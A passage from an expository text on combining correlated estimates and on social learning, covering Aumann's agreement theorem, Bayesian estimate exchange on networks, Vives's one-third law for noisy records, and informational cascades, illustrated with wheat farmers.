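| Best possible weights | 0.229 | 0.250 | 0.200 |
| A's reading alone | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Weights that assume ρ = 0 | 0.232 | 0.280 | 0.328 |
| Weights that assume ρ = 0.8 | 0.467 | 0.333 | 0.200 |
| Simple average | 0.363 | 0.438 | 0.513 |

Someone who wrongly assumes a correlation of 0.8 believes the variance is 0.2, when it could be more than twice that. Lista warns that assuming a perfect correlation is not always cautious. In this example, it would imply that the two readings together give the exact yield. The cautious assumption here is a correlation of 0.5, which leads A to use only its own reading and guarantees a variance of 0.25 whatever the true correlation is.

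The number of variances and correlations to estimate grows quickly with the number of sources. With 4 sources, there are 4 variances and 6 correlations, and with 20 sources, there are 20 variances and 190 correlations. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of fifty years of research, notes that the estimates become especially unstable when forecast errors are highly correlated.

Clemen and Winkler (1986), in *Combining Economic Forecasts*, combined forecasts of the growth of US gross national product from four econometric models, using the models' past errors to estimate the weights. The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.82 to 0.96. In one case, with weights estimated from only five past quarters, the four forecasts ranged from 3.3 to 8.5 percent. The weights ranged from −2.4 to 3.4, and the combined forecast was −9.0 percent. Actual growth was 6.8 percent.

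Clemen and Winkler then compared several methods, this time estimating the weights from 20 past quarters. Replacing the estimated weights with a simple average reduced the mean squared error by 17.6 percent on average. Keeping the estimated variances but setting all correlations to zero reduced it by 17.4 percent. They knew that the independence assumption was false, but it worked because the four models were about equally accurate, so ignoring their correlations produced nearly equal weights.

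The formula for two sources explains this success. If σ_A = σ_B, the best weights are one half each, whatever ρ is, so estimating ρ can only add noise. Similarly, Clemen's review reports a simulation by Derek Bunn and I. Topping in which assuming independence improved the combined forecast when there were fewer than 30 past observations, the correlation was positive and the variances were roughly equal. *Learning from Forecast Errors* (2020) cites work by Jeremy Smith and Kenneth Wallis for the general point that the "optimal" combination need not beat a simple average once the weights have to be estimated.

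Simple averages are safe only when the sources are about equally precise. In the wheat example, A is four times as precise as B, and the simple average is worse than A's reading alone at every correlation in the table. Assuming independence also adds considerable error in this example when the true correlation is high.

Several methods lie between trusting the estimated correlations and ignoring them. One is to forbid negative weights. *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging* (2025) explains that this amounts to shrinking the estimated variances and covariances. At ρ = 0.8 in the wheat example, the constraint gives the same weights as lowering the covariance from 0.4 to 0.25 and B's variance from 1 to 0.7. But if the correlation really is that high, A can no longer cancel a shared error.

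Clemen and Winkler tried a Bayesian method whose prior gave all four models the same variance and every pair a correlation of 0.7. They counted this prior as a chosen number of past observations, and the larger that number, the closer the weights came to being equal. The method did about as well as the simple average. Schmittlein, Kim and Morrison (1990) worked out which strategy is best for combining two forecasts when their variances and covariances have to be estimated from past forecasts.

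Even when the weights are equal, ρ matters because it also determines how much to trust the average. For the ten agronomists who each read 1 and estimated 0.5, the pooled estimate was 0.91 with independent errors. If ρ is 0.2, their plots give only as much information as 3.6 independent plots, and the pooled estimate is 0.78. Extremizing the average estimate would mean multiplying it by 1.82 in the first case and by 1.56 in the second.

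## Exchanging estimates until everyone agrees

When A and B have one reading each and both know ρ, a single exchange of estimates is enough for them to agree, because each can recover the other's reading. In a larger group, people may still have different estimates after one exchange. If each agronomist hears only from neighbours, for example, the neighbours' second estimates reflect information from people farther away, which gives everyone a reason to revise again.

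### Aumann's theorem

Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two people have the same prior and their probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities are equal. The same is true of estimates of a number. The theorem depends on the common prior, an assumption that economists and philosophers dispute.

To see why it holds, imagine an outsider who has the same prior as A and B and knows only what is common knowledge between them. Suppose it is common knowledge that A gives a probability of 0.4 that the field will beat the district average and B gives 0.7. The outsider does not know what A observed, but knows that A would give 0.4 after any observation A might have made. Averaging over those observations, the outsider's probability must be 0.4. The same reasoning about B makes it 0.7. The outsider can have only one probability, so A and B must give the same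 probability.

Two people can know each other's probabilities and still disagree. In an example of Aumann's, someone draws a number from 1 to 4 at random. A learns only whether it is above 2, B learns only whether it is 4, and each estimates the probability that it is either 1 or 4. Suppose the number is 1. A says 1/2, and would have said 1/2 whatever the number was. B can rule out only 4 and says 1/3. A knows that the number is 1 or 2, so A can work out B's answer without hearing it. Each therefore knows the other's probability, but the probabilities are not common knowledge. B thinks the number could be 3, and in that case A would think it could be 4, so B might be certain of the answer.

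The disagreement ends if A and B tell each other their estimates. When B says 1/3, both know that the number is not 4. If A then repeats 1/2, B can also rule out 3, because if the number were 3, A would now be sure of it and would say 0. B concludes that the number is 1 or 2 and moves to 1/2.

### Talking until nobody revises

In *We Can't Disagree Forever*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982) proved that this procedure always ends in agreement when each person has only finitely many possible observations. Each informative announcement lets the listener rule out at least one possibility. There are only finitely many to rule out, so the announcements eventually stop being informative. From then on, anyone who has followed the conversation can predict every figure. The figures are therefore common knowledge, and Aumann's theorem implies that they are equal.

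The same counting limits how long the process can take. Mossel and Tamuz (2014) show in *Opinion Exchange Dynamics* that if there are K possible combinations of observations and n people in a connected network, no one changes their answer more than K times and the process ends within K × n rounds.

For any number n, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis construct a case in which two people repeat the same conflicting probabilities for n − 1 steps and agree at the next one. In *Rational Dialogues* (2023), they prove that almost any finite exchange of probabilities could be the start of a conversation between two perfect Bayesians. For example, two people could trade the figure 1/4 back and forth four times and then jump to 3/4. The only exception is when one person claims certainty, because the other must then agree at once. Apart from that case, no one can show from the transcript of an argument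 alone that either speaker is irrational.

### Agreement that pools nothing

People can agree without having combined what they know. Suppose A and B each flip a fair coin, look only at their own, and estimate the probability that the coins match. Whatever A sees, B's coin matches it with probability one half, so A's estimate is one half, and B's is too by the same reasoning. Both estimates are predictable, so they are common knowledge from the start, and A and B learn nothing by repeating them. If either revealed their coin, the other would know whether the coins match.

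*From Agreement to Asymptotic Learning* (Mossel, Sly and Tamuz, 2013) extends the case to any number of agents. Each agent sees the flip of a different fair coin and estimates the probability that the total number of heads is odd. Everyone's estimate is one half, so they all agree but learn nothing from each other, however many of them there are.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that such cases are rare, in the sense that if the probabilities of the possible observations are picked at random, one exchange of figures pools all their information with probability 1. The forum post *Review We Can't Disagree Forever* illustrates this with slightly loaded dice, and biased coins work too. If both coins land heads 51 percent of the time, someone who sees heads gives a probability of 0.51 that they match, and someone who sees tails gives 0.49, so each person can tell from the other's figure how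 the other coin landed. This requires exact reports. If A and B round to the nearest tenth, they both report one half whatever they see.

### Why normal signals rule this out

When θ and all the signals are jointly normal, people who exchange estimates until they agree end up with the estimate they would have made by pooling their signals. If all the variables are measured from their means, this shared estimate X is a weighted sum of the signals.

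The error θ − X must be uncorrelated with agent i's signal s_i. Otherwise agent i could reduce the error by adding a small multiple of s_i to X, so X would not be agent i's best estimate. Since everyone's estimate is X, the error is uncorrelated with every signal. For jointly normal variables, an error that is uncorrelated with each signal is independent of all of them together. Someone who saw every signal would therefore still expect an error of zero and estimate X, so X is the pooled estimate.

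Only the last step fails for the coins. Whether they match is independent of each coin separately, but the two coins together determine it.

The proof does not require the agents' errors to be independent. In the wheat example with ρ = 0.8, A and B both began at 0.8 and moved to 0.67 on hearing each other's estimates. The 0.67 is the pooled estimate, and it is agreement in Aumann's sense. Their matching first estimates were not yet agreement, because neither could have been sure that the other would say 0.8.

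In a more extreme case, exchanging estimates brings out information that is useless by itself. Suppose A weighs the harvest on a scale whose error has variance 1 and is the only source of error. B knows nothing about the harvest but has tested the scale and knows that it reads 0.5 too high. A reads 2 and says 1, while B says 0. From A's estimate, B recovers the reading of 2, subtracts 0.5, and says 1.5, which is the exact yield. A then adopts this estimate. Here A's reading was informative by itself. In a normal model, at least one person's information must be, because if no signal is correlated with θ, the signals together are uninformative about it too.

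The proof also extends to conversations in which X is not a weighted sum of signals, for example because people rounded their early figures, as long as their exact final estimates coincide. Let x* be the pooled estimate, which is always a weighted sum. The errors θ − X and θ − x* are both uncorrelated with every signal, so the gap x* − X is also uncorrelated with every signal, and therefore with x*. Both errors are also uncorrelated with X, the first because everyone knows X and the second because X depends only on the signals. The gap is therefore uncorrelated with both x* and X, so its variance is zero.

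Mossel and colleagues prove a similar theorem for questions with two possible answers. They assume that people's signals are independent once the true answer is fixed, and show that if people agree on a probability, it is the one they would hold after seeing every signal. The proof uses each signal's log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of the signal's probability under one answer divided by its probability under the other. Because the signals are independent given the answer, these ratios add up, and the pooled probability rises with their sum. In the cases where the group agrees on, say, 0.7, no one can predict the pooled probability from their own ratio, since they would otherwise revise their estimate. The pooled probability is uncorrelated with each ratio in these cases, and so with their sum. But because it always rises with the sum, the two must be correlated unless the sum does not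 vary. The sum, and with it the pooled probability, is therefore the same in all these cases.

The normal theorem allows any pattern of correlation between errors but requires joint normality, while the other theorem allows signals with any distribution but no shared errors. In both, the pooled answer rises steadily with a sum to which each person contributes one term. This fails in the coin example, where zero or two heads mean the coins match and one head means they don't. If the log-likelihood ratios are only uncorrelated given the answer, people can agree without pooling all their information, but Mossel and colleagues show that the chance of agreeing on the wrong answer still falls at least as fast as 1/n as the group size n grows.

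Their theorem applies however the group reached agreement. For instance, it covers a result by Rosenberg, Solan and Vieille in which people consider what they will learn later when choosing their announcements. *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* (2022) proves that if everyone hears everyone and the signals are of this kind, everyone has the pooled probability once each person has spoken in turn.

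### Calculating the estimates on a network

The proof for normal signals shows where a conversation ends, but not how people compute each new estimate or how long the conversation takes. Mossel, Olsman and Tamuz (2016), in *Efficient Bayesian Learning in Social Networks with Gaussian Estimators*, answer both questions for N people in a connected network. Each person has one reading with an independent error of variance σ², and the prior is flat. In every round, each person tells their neighbours their current estimate, hears theirs, and updates on everything heard so far. DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003), in *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*, had studied essentially the same model and shown that everyone ends with the pooled estimate, which here is the simple average of all N readings.

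Every figure that anyone announces is a weighted sum of the original readings, with weights that add up to one. At the start this is obvious, because each person announces their own reading. Suppose it is true up to some round, and that agent w has the figures r_1, r_2 and so on in memory, including w's own reading. Let a_jv be the weight of figure r_j on person v's reading. The covariance between the errors of two figures is then

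C_jk = σ² × (the sum over all v of a_jv a_kv)

Agent w can now combine the figures by Winkler's rule for sources with correlated errors, which weights each figure in proportion to the sum of its row in the inverse of C. If w can work out one figure from the others, w drops it first, because otherwise C has no inverse. Each figure is a weighted sum of readings, so the new estimate is too, and w's listeners can use its weights in the next round.

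These weights depend on who talks to whom but not on anyone's reading, so a person with a map of the network could calculate everyone's weights for every round before anyone shares an estimate. Each round requires solving N sets of linear equations, each with at most N unknowns, which a computer can do easily even when N is in the hundreds.

### A line of three people

Suppose three agronomists, L, M and R, farm along a road. M talks to L and R, who never talk to each other. Each harvests one plot, and their readings are 2, 1 and 0.6.

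| | L's estimate | M's estimate | R's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before talking | 2 | 1 | 0.6 |
| After the first exchange | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| After the second exchange | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

In the first exchange, M hears both of the other readings and averages all three. L and R each hear only M's reading and average it with their own.

In the second exchange, L hears M's new figure of 1.2. L's memory now contains 2, 1 and 1.2, and L knows that the last is one third of each reading. Taking σ² as 1, the row sums of the inverse, y_1, y_2 and y_3, solve

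y_1 + y_3/3 = 1

y_2 + y_3/3 = 1

(y_1 + y_2 + y_3)/3 = 1

The solution is 0, 0 and 3, so L gives all the weight to M's figure and none to the two readings, which M's figure already includes. The total, 3, is the precision of an estimate based on three plots. R does the same, and M hears nothing new. If L had averaged the 1.2 with the earlier 1.5, L would have counted two of the readings twice, an error that DeMarzo and colleagues call persuasion bias.

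If the wheat example's prior replaces the flat one, L's estimates are 1, 1 and then 0.9. The second is the same as the first because M's reading is exactly what L expected. The third changes because M has since heard from R. An estimate can therefore stay the same for a round and change later, which makes it harder to tell when the process has finished.

### How many rounds it takes

Information travels one link per round, so the process takes at least D rounds, where D is the network's diameter, the number of links between the two people who are farthest apart. Mossel and colleagues prove that it takes at most 2ND rounds in a network of N people.

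The first half of the proof shows that nobody revises their estimate more than N times. A person revises only after hearing a figure they could not have calculated from what they had already heard. Each such figure gives them another independent equation in the N unknown readings, and there can be at most N of these equations.

The second half shows that if anyone's estimate stays the same for 2D rounds, everybody has agreed. Suppose u keeps saying x. A neighbour who has heard x can make an estimate at least as accurate as x. But u hears the neighbour's estimate too and still prefers x, so x is at least as accurate as that estimate. The two are therefore equally accurate. If they differed, u could do better by averaging them, so the neighbour must also be saying x. This holds for all of u's 2D rounds except one at each end. Applying the same argument to the neighbour's neighbours excludes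 another round at each end, and after D steps the argument covers everyone, with one round left in which they all say x. So until the group agrees, everyone must revise at least once in every 2D rounds, and with at most N revisions each, the process ends within 2ND rounds.

In a tree, a network without loops, D rounds are enough. After t rounds, each person's estimate is the plain average of all the readings within t links. To extend the average by one link, a person multiplies each neighbour's estimate by the number of readings in it, adds up the results, and subtracts the extra copies of repeated readings. Because there are no loops, each new reading arrives through only one neighbour, and the repeated readings are exactly those in the person's own average from two rounds before. Each of these is counted once per neighbour, so the person subtracts that average multiplied by its number of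 readings and by one less than the number of neighbours. A and B remove the double-counted prior in the same way.

For example, in an organisation of 1,023 people with ten levels, where each manager has two subordinates, the people furthest apart are 18 links from each other. Everyone has the average of all 1,023 readings after 18 rounds, while the general limit is 36,828 rounds.

Mossel and colleagues prove that D rounds also suffice in highly symmetric networks, where all pairs of people the same distance apart occupy equivalent positions. Examples include rings and the hypercube, where each person's position is a string of zeros and ones and neighbours differ in one digit.

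Small changes to the network can remove this speed. In their simulations, moving two or three pairs of links at random in a symmetric network raised the number of rounds to about N/d, where d is the number of neighbours each person has. Random networks with d neighbours each also took about N/d rounds. With 1,024 people and ten neighbours each, that is about 100 rounds, compared with 10 in the intact hypercube. The readings still spread quickly, but they arrive in overlapping mixtures that take many equations to separate. Mossel and colleagues conjectured, but did not prove, that the number of rounds grows at most in proportion to N.

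### What people learn about distant readings

Everyone ends with the average of all the readings, but on some networks they learn little else about each other's readings. Mossel and colleagues measure this by the variance left in one person's best guess of another's reading at the end, as a share of σ². A share of zero means the person knows the reading exactly.

The remaining share of the variance in another person's reading is always zero for neighbours, because their first announcement is their reading. In a star with one person at the centre and three around them, each outer person ends up knowing the centre's reading and the average of the other two, so the share for each of those two is one half. In a tree, the share is 1 − 1/h, where h is the number of people at the same distance and in the same branch. In the organisation with ten levels, the head learns the average of the 256 people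 at the bottom of each half, and 99.6 percent of the variance in any one of their readings remains. In a hypercube of 1,024 people, the share is 96 percent for someone five links away.

A line gives no such protection, because h is 1 for everybody. L can triple M's 1.2 and subtract 2 and 1 to find that R's reading was 0.6. The random networks probably give very little protection either, because in the simulations every person gained d new equations in each of N/d rounds, which is enough to solve for all N readings. Privacy in this model therefore comes from a degree of symmetry that most real networks lack.

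### What the agents must know and remember

These results ask a lot of people, but the proofs do not all need the same things.

People must know the network to calculate the algorithm's weights, which DeMarzo and colleagues thought unrealistic. Mossel and colleagues reply that people strictly need only the covariances between their neighbours' estimates, which they might learn some other way. The proof that agreement means pooling, which uses the gap x* − X, still works when people are unsure who talks to whom, provided they share a probability distribution over the possible networks and the network is independent of the yield and the readings. But the arithmetic is no longer simple, because people's beliefs about the network, and so the weights, would change with every figure they heard.

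The limit of 2ND rounds depends on perfect memory because it is derived by counting the equations each person has stored. Someone who forgets old figures might revise without making progress. But in a tree, people need to remember only their neighbours' latest figures and their own estimate from two rounds before. For the pooling proof, it is enough that each person's final estimate still makes the best use of their own reading.

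Every proof requires exact numbers at some stage. The count of rounds requires them throughout, and Mossel and colleagues assume that people can store and calculate with numbers to unlimited precision. In the line of three, an error of 0.05 in M's second figure becomes an error of 0.15 when L works out R's reading. The pooling proof allows rounding in earlier reports but not in the final ones. Two people who estimate 0.8 and 1.2 tonnes but report to the nearest tonne may both keep saying 1 forever, even though their estimates differ.

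Everyone must also interpret the others' estimates as a Bayesian would, not as bids in a negotiation. *Review We Can't Disagree Forever* doubts that people can do this for long, because they will often not know what a revised probability implies about the other person's evidence.

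## Learning from choices seen through noise

The conversations that lead people to the pooled estimate depend on exact figures. People also learn from others' choices, which they often see through less exact measures, such as a sales total or a survey average. This noise slows learning far more than one would expect from its size, because people add less of their own information to the record of past choices as they learn more from it.

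### Choices seen exactly

Suppose farmers sow a new variety of wheat one after another, before anyone has harvested it. The state θ is now the best sowing rate minus the usual rate, in units of 10 kilograms of seed per hectare. Each farmer has run a private trial, which gives a signal of θ with precision τ_ε and an independent error. The penalty is the squared difference between the rate a farmer chooses and the best rate, so each farmer sows at their estimate of the best rate.

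The *public belief* is the belief of an outsider who has seen every choice but no trial. After t − 1 farmers have sown, it has mean m_{t−1} and precision τ_{t−1}. Farmer t combines it with the signal s_t and chooses

x_t = a_t s_t + (1 − a_t)m_{t−1}, where a_t = τ_ε/(τ_ε + τ_{t−1})

Everyone knows m_{t−1} and a_t, so everyone can solve for s_t. Each choice therefore adds a whole signal to the public belief, and after t farmers

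τ_t = τ0 + tτ_ε

Public precision grows in proportion to the number of choices, just as it would if the farmers published their trial results.

The farmers imitate each other more and more. If the prior and each trial have a precision of 1, the hundredth farmer gives their own trial a weight of only 1/101. But if the public mean is 0.5 and this farmer sows at 0.51, others can work out that the trial showed 1.51. Chamley points out that imitation does no harm as long as observers can recover trial results from such small differences.

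Magnifying also enlarges any error in what observers see. Suppose they misjudge each sowing rate with a standard deviation of 0.1, or one kilogram per hectare. The first farmer gives the trial a weight of one half, so the error doubles to 0.2, which is small compared with the trial's own error of 1. If the public belief were as precise when the hundredth farmer sowed as it would be without these misjudgments, the error would grow to 10.1, and the choice would carry only about 1 percent of the trial's information.

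### A noisy record

*How Fast do Rational Agents Learn?* (Vives, 1993) showed how much this effect slows learning in a market, and *Learning from Others* (Vives, 1997) studied it in a model where people only try to predict a number. In each round, a very large new generation of farmers runs its trials, studies the record and sows. The record shows the average sowing rate in each past round plus an error u_t with precision τ_u, perhaps because the seed merchant's figures include sales for other uses.

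In a large generation, the independent trial errors cancel out. The record for round t therefore shows

p_t = a_tθ + (1 − a_t)m_{t−1} + u_t

An outsider can subtract the known middle term and divide by a_t, which leaves θ + u_t/a_t. This is a signal with precision τ_u a_t², so

τ_t = τ_{t−1} + τ_u a_t²

If the merchant's figures were exact, the first round would reveal θ completely. Chamley notes that the noise also has to affect the total, because individual farmers' quirks would cancel out just as their trial errors do.

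A more precise public belief lowers a_t, because farmers have less reason to rely on a single trial. The merchant's error stays the same size, so each new figure is less informative about θ. Public precision still grows without limit. If it levelled off, a_t would stay above some positive number, and each round would add at least a fixed amount of precision, which is a contradiction.

The table shows what happens when τ0, τ_ε and τ_u are all 1. The last column gives the benchmark in which one farmer sows per round and everyone sees the choice exactly.

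| Round | Weight on own trial | Precision added | Public precision | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.20 | 1.45 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 1.61 | 4 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 2.41 | 11 |
| 100 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 5.78 | 101 |
| 1,000 | 0.07 | 0.005 | 13.4 | 1,001 |

### The one-third power law

Vives (2009), in *Learning from others and herding*, gives a short argument for the long-run growth rate. Suppose that public precision eventually grows like Kt^v for some constants K and v. Once it is large, a_t is close to τ_ε/τ_t, or (τ_ε/K)t^(−v). Round t then adds a precision of about

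τ_u a_t² ≈ (τ_uτ_ε²/K²) t^(−2v)

Adding this up over all rounds to t gives

(τ_uτ_ε²/K²) × t^(1−2v)/(1 − 2v)

This total must itself equal Kt^v. Matching the powers of t gives v = 1 − 2v, so v = 1/3. Matching the constants gives K³ = 3τ_uτ_ε², so in the long run

τ_t ≈ (3τ_uτ_ε²)^(1/3) × t^(1/3)

Manuel Amador and Pierre-Olivier Weill found an exact formula for a version with continuous time, which Vives reports:

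(τ_ε + τ_t)³ = (τ_ε + τ0)³ + 3τ_uτ_ε²t

With all precisions equal to 1, this also gives a public precision of 13.4 at t = 1,000.

Less noise raises the constant but leaves the exponent at one third. Halving the variance of the merchant's error halves the number of rounds needed to reach a high precision, but doubling that precision still takes about eight times as many rounds. Halving the typical error of the public belief, which is the square root of its variance, takes 64 times as many rounds, compared with four times in the benchmark.

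Vives illustrates the difference by saying that if 10 more rounds would be enough without noise, about 1,000 are needed with it. This figure comes from the exponent alone, since the cube root of 1,000 is 10, and the exact number depends on the precisions. In the example, the noisy record takes about 570 rounds to reach a precision of 11, which the benchmark reaches in 10. With only one farmer sowing per round and a noisy record, it would take about 580, because the farmer's own trial error would not cancel out.

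The same formulas apply if the same people choose in every round and each has only one trial result throughout. No one person can affect the average, so each chooses their best estimate every time. In the example, the standard deviation of their estimates around the group's average falls from 0.5 in the first round to 0.07 in the thousandth. Vives adapts the title of Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis's paper to say that people cannot disagree forever but can disagree for a long time.

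Vives also connects the model to manufacturing. Kenneth Arrow's 1962 paper on learning by doing cites a finding that the labour needed to build the nth airframe is proportional to n^(−1/3), a fall of about 20 percent with each doubling of output. The model predicts this exponent if costs depend on how close workers come to an unknown best method and workers see only a noisy average of what others do. The match is weak evidence for the model, because other studies find falls of up to 30 percent, which correspond to an exponent of about −1/2.

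### When learning is faster

People learn θ much faster from others' choices if some people already know it. Suppose one farmer in ten knows θ exactly. These farmers ignore the record, so the average choice always gives θ a weight of at least 0.1, and every round adds at least 0.01 to public precision. After 1,000 rounds, public precision is about 28 instead of 13, and after 10,000 it is about 141 instead of 30. Vives proved in 1993 that learning returns to the standard rate whenever a positive share of people are perfectly informed.

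Even if the one farmer in ten had a trial with a precision of 100, these farmers would also come to rely mainly on the record once its precision far exceeded 100. The one-third law holds whenever the average precision of private information is finite.

Learning is also faster when the record depends on θ directly. In Vives's 1993 market, firms produce a good without knowing a cost they will face later, such as a charge for pollution damage. The price reveals information about this cost only through how much the firms produce, so learning is slow. If the firms are instead uncertain about the strength of demand, the price reflects demand however much they produce, and they learn at the standard rate.

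### When signals cost money

So far, each farmer has had a free trial. Burguet and Vives (2000), in *Social learning and costly information acquisition*, let people choose how precise a signal to buy. A person who buys precision γ at cost C(γ) has an expected total loss of

1/(τ + γ) + C(γ)

where τ is the public precision. The best purchase, if it is positive, satisfies C′(γ) = 1/(τ + γ)². As τ grows, the gain from the first bit of private information falls toward zero. If that first bit has a positive marginal cost, C′(0), people stop buying once public precision reaches 1/√C′(0), so public precision can never grow without limit.

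Suppose each unit of precision costs 0.04. Everyone then buys just enough to bring their total precision to 5. The first generation starts with a prior precision of 1 and buys 4 units. Earlier choices let later generations buy less, but their expected squared error stays at 0.2.

This can happen even when everyone sees earlier choices exactly. Suppose farmers sow one at a time and a trial with a precision of 1 costs 0.01. The first nine farmers run trials, which brings public precision to 10. Another trial would reduce the expected squared error by only 1/110, which is less than the trial costs, so the tenth farmer and everyone after copy. *Herding with costly information* shows more generally that people with a rich set of choices eventually learn the truth only if, however small the cost, some of them can obtain some informative signal at that cost or less.

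If the first bit of precision costs almost nothing, so that C′(0) = 0, public precision does grow without limit, but more slowly than with free signals. When the cost is proportional to γ^λ, with λ above 1, public precision grows like t^r, where

r = (λ − 1)/(3λ + 1)

With a quadratic cost (λ = 2), r is 1/7, and doubling public precision takes about 128 times as many rounds. As λ rises, r approaches 1/3, because signals up to a fixed precision become almost free.

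### Passing estimates along a chain

*Slow Convergence of Interacting Kalman Filters in Word-of-Mouth Social Learning* (Krishnamurthy and Rojas, 2024) studies a chain in which only the first person sees a new signal each round. This person updates the public belief and passes the new estimate to the next person, who hears it with some error. The next person infers what they can about the signal, updates the public belief in turn, and passes on an estimate, again with some error. The last person's belief becomes the public belief that everyone uses in the next round.

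With two people, this is the same as one farmer sowing per round with a noisy record, so precision grows like t^(1/3). A third person lowers the exponent to 1/7. When public precision τ is high, the first person gives the new signal a weight proportional to 1/τ. The second person has to undo this weight to recover the signal, which multiplies the variance of the hearing error by about τ². The recovered signal has precision proportional to 1/τ², so the second person gives it a weight proportional to 1/τ³. Undoing that weight multiplies the variance of the third person's hearing error by about τ⁶. Each round therefore adds precision proportional to τ^(−6), and the total grows like t^(1/7). In a chain of m people, the exponent is 1/(2^m − 1).

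If the prior variance and all error variances are 1, public precision after 1,000 rounds is about 13.4 in a chain of two but only about 2.8 in a chain of three.

Krishnamurthy and Rojas's remedy is for everyone except the last person to treat the public belief as less precise than it is, and increasingly so over time. In the extreme case, these people ignore the public belief and pass on the figure they heard. The last person in a chain of three then receives each signal with a total error variance of 3, and public precision after 1,000 rounds is 334. The last person must still give the public belief its full weight, because otherwise public precision would stay bounded.

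Adopting the last person's belief isn't good for everyone. In a chain of three without the remedy, the first person could reach a precision of 1,001 after 1,000 rounds by ignoring the public belief and tracking the signals. Da Col, Rojas and Krishnamurthy (2025), in *On Word-of-Mouth and Private-Prior Sequential Social Learning*, found that in chains that estimate the state of a changing system, too, some people benefit from the last person's belief and others do worse.

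A hierarchy has the same problem if only people at the bottom see signals and everyone defers to the person at the top. The error variance then falls like t^(−β), and *Do Hierarchical Networks Actually Learn?* (2026) shows that each relay on a shortest path from the bottom to the top at least halves β, however many people there are. An organisation with ten levels has eight relays between the bottom and the top, so β is at most 1/256. With exact figures, the ten-level organisation in the earlier example needed 18 rounds to pool all its information.

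### Why more public information can hurt

Farmers who choose their own best sowing rate ignore the value of their choices to later farmers. In the first round of the example, each farmer gives the trial a weight of 0.5 and has an expected squared error of 0.5. If they all raised the weight to 0.55, their expected squared error would rise by 1 percent, to 0.505, but the precision they add to the record would rise by 21 percent, from 0.25 to 0.3025. Chamley explains that a small move away from someone's own best choice does that person very little harm and gives others a much larger benefit.

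Vives compared people's choices with the best rule that a planner could set without seeing anyone's signal. For any public precision, the planner would have people give more weight to their own signals than they do. In one case, with τ0 = 1, τ_ε = 0.5, τ_u = 5 and a discount factor of 0.95 per round, the welfare loss from people following their own best estimates was around 25 percent.

Even under the planner's rule, public precision grows only like t^(1/3). Growth in proportion to t would require every generation to keep a fixed weight on its own trials, and the errors in those trials would then keep farmers from ever getting close to the best sowing rate. In the word-of-mouth chain, people can pass on raw figures without making their own choices worse, but a farmer has to sow at the rate that others see.

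Because people already rely too much on the record, giving them more public information at the start can make later generations worse off. Suppose that τ_ε = 1 and the record is fairly accurate, with τ_u = 20. If the prior precision is 0.5, the first generation give their trials a weight of 2/3, and public precision rises to 9.4. If an agency first publishes a study that raises the prior precision to 1, the first generation give their trials a weight of 1/2, and public precision rises only to 6.

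The study reduces the first generation's expected squared error from 0.67 to 0.50, but it raises the second generation's from 0.096 to 0.143 and leaves every later generation worse off. By the sixth generation, the combined losses exceed the first generation's gain. Vives shows that this reversal cannot happen when the initial public precision is at least 8/27 of τ_u.

If people have to buy their signals, public information also leads them to buy less. Burguet and Vives found that more public information can reduce welfare even when a planner controls how much people buy.

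The harm in the farmers' example occurs because a whole generation chooses at once, before any of its members can learn from the others. In the continuous-time formula, a higher τ0 raises public precision at every later date. Amador and Weill (2012), in *Learning from private and public observations of othersʼ actions*, showed that if people learn only from a public record of this kind, releasing information at the start increases their total knowledge at all times and raises welfare.

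They found the opposite when people also observe some choices privately, such as those of their neighbours. A public release makes everyone's choices less informative, so people learn less from their neighbours, and their own later choices then reveal less to others. Total knowledge is higher at first, but in the long run its precision is lower by an amount that grows like log t. If people are patient enough, a small release therefore reduces welfare, though a large enough one still helps.

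## Learning from choices between a few options

A choice between two varieties shows only whether the farmer's estimate was above or below a threshold, whereas a sowing rate can be adjusted in small steps. As the record of earlier choices grows, fewer trials are strong enough to change anyone's choice, so learning slows far more than under the one-third law for noisy sowing rates.

### Cascades

Suppose farmers choose one after another between an old wheat variety and a new one, and everyone sees all the earlier choices in order. The state θ is now +1 if the new variety is better and −1 if the old one is, with equal probability. Each farmer wants only to pick the better variety and has run a private trial. We start with a simple trial that comes out either for or against the new variety and is right 70 percent of the time.

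The first farmer follows their own trial. If the second farmer's trial contradicts the first farmer's choice, the evidence is balanced, and we assume the second farmer also follows their own trial. If both adopt the new variety, the third farmer knows of two favourable trials and adopts even if their own trial is unfavourable. The fourth farmer therefore learns nothing from the third farmer's choice, faces the same decision, and adopts too. Economists call this an *informational cascade*, in which people ignore their private information and learning stops.

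With these trials, a cascade starts as soon as one variety is two choices ahead. The chance that it starts on the worse variety is 0.3²/(0.7² + 0.3²), or about 16 percent, however many farmers follow. If the farmers pooled a hundred trials instead, the worse variety would almost never come out ahead.

Vives credits the model to a 1992 paper by Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch, and retells an example that Abhijit Banerjee published the same year. A hundred people choose between restaurants A and B, and everyone initially believes that A is better with probability 0.51. Ninety-nine have private news favouring B, but the one person with news favouring A chooses first. The second person's news cancels the first person's, so the second relies on the prior and picks A. Everyone else also picks A.

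Vives traces these failures to people ignoring what others can learn from their choices, combined with two assumptions. The first is that there are only a few options, so choices do not reveal exact estimates as sowing rates do. The second is that private evidence has a maximum strength. Banerjee's model has a continuous range of options, but people still copy because only the exact right option earns a reward.

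### Why normal signals prevent a permanent wrong herd

Now let each farmer's trial give a normal signal s of θ, with error variance σ². The trial's log-likelihood ratio in favour of the new variety, in natural logarithms, is

L = 2s/σ²

An outsider who sees only the choices has a public log-likelihood ratio, ℓ, which starts at zero. Each farmer adds L to ℓ and adopts the new variety if the sum is positive. Because s can take any value, a strong enough trial can outweigh any ℓ, so every choice depends at least slightly on the farmer's own trial and a cascade never starts.

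Smith and Sørensen (1996), in *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning*, distinguished cascades from *herds*, in which everyone makes the same choice from some point on. They showed that a herd always forms, even where cascades never do, and that it can settle on the wrong option only if there is a limit to how strong one person's private evidence can be. Normal signals have no such limit, so the farmers all end up choosing the better variety.

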